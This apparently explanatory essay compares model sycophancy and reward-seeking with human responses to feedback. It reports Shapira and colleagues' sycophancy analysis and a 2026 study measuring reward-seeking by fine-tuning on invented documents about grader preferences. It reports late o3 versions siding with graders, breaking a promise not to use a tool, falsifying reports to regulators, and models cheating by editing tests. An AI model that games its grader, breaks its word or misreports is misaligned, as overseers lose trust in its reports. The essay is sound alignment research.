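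Sycophancy also doesn't require the model to think about the person judging it. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give, and those frequencies shift to match the rater's bias. The data don't have to come from people either. The preference pairs for the smaller Olmo 3 model came from other models, and that stage of training still more than doubled its sycophantic agreement. So sycophancy resembles a pupil's wish to please the teacher only in its outcome.

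### Siding with the grader

A model that does reason about its evaluator would be a closer match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to do what they intend.

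The researchers therefore created a conflict between the two. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader favours double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership favours single ones. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

gap = (share of double quotes when the grader favours them) − (share when the leadership favours them)

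A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants, so they contain no model behaviour to imitate. Giving the two parties opposite preferences matters because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The measure generally identified the party each model was trained to please, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the measure to four stages of one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against the users, the leadership and an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts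 that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then decide whether to break the promise to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were reversed |
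|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one, so the increase doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The late version had already broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. The documents therefore mainly led it to keep its word when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

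Both versions reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring this out, so counting such remarks would not have revealed how different the versions were. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group had trained on coding tasks where they could cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

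The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, and fine-tuning on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. Still, of all the findings on models, this is the closest parallel to a learner whose attention has moved from the task to the evaluator.

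### Do the causes match?

In Kluger and DeNisi's theory, a person who falls short of a standard can work harder, lower the standard, reject the feedback or give up. The response depends on what the person wants and how much effort that seems worth. A low score can't discourage a model in this way, because the training program sets how many attempts the model makes and how its parameters change after each one. A model may well write like a discouraged person, but that would not make the updates to its parameters smaller.

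The harm also takes a different form. A student who worries about looking stupid does worse on the graded task, whereas a reward-seeking model may do better on it, because working out what the grader wants is a good way to score highly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that when researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. By Kluger and DeNisi's theory, students should do better when their attention is off the evaluation. Reward-seeking does damage where the grader is wrong or absent, as when o3 broke its promise. A reward-seeking model is more like a student who has learned to write for the examiner, which is a real problem in schools but not the one that Kluger and DeNisi's theory explains.

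Models may come closer to rejecting feedback than the mechanics of training suggest, because every update changes the parameters but may not change what the developer hoped to change. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it might learn only that this grader checks for lies. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from an earlier study that training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

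The remedies differ because the causes do. A teacher can withhold the grade and give the pupil only the comment, which leaves the pupil free to think about the work. In RL on scores, the model has only the score to learn from, so the developer has to correct what the score rewards. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example where agreeing with the user's false belief about 2/5 earned an extra 0.2, the penalty would be 0.2, and the model would still agree 20% of the time, as it did before training. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a way to recognise when the user's belief is false.
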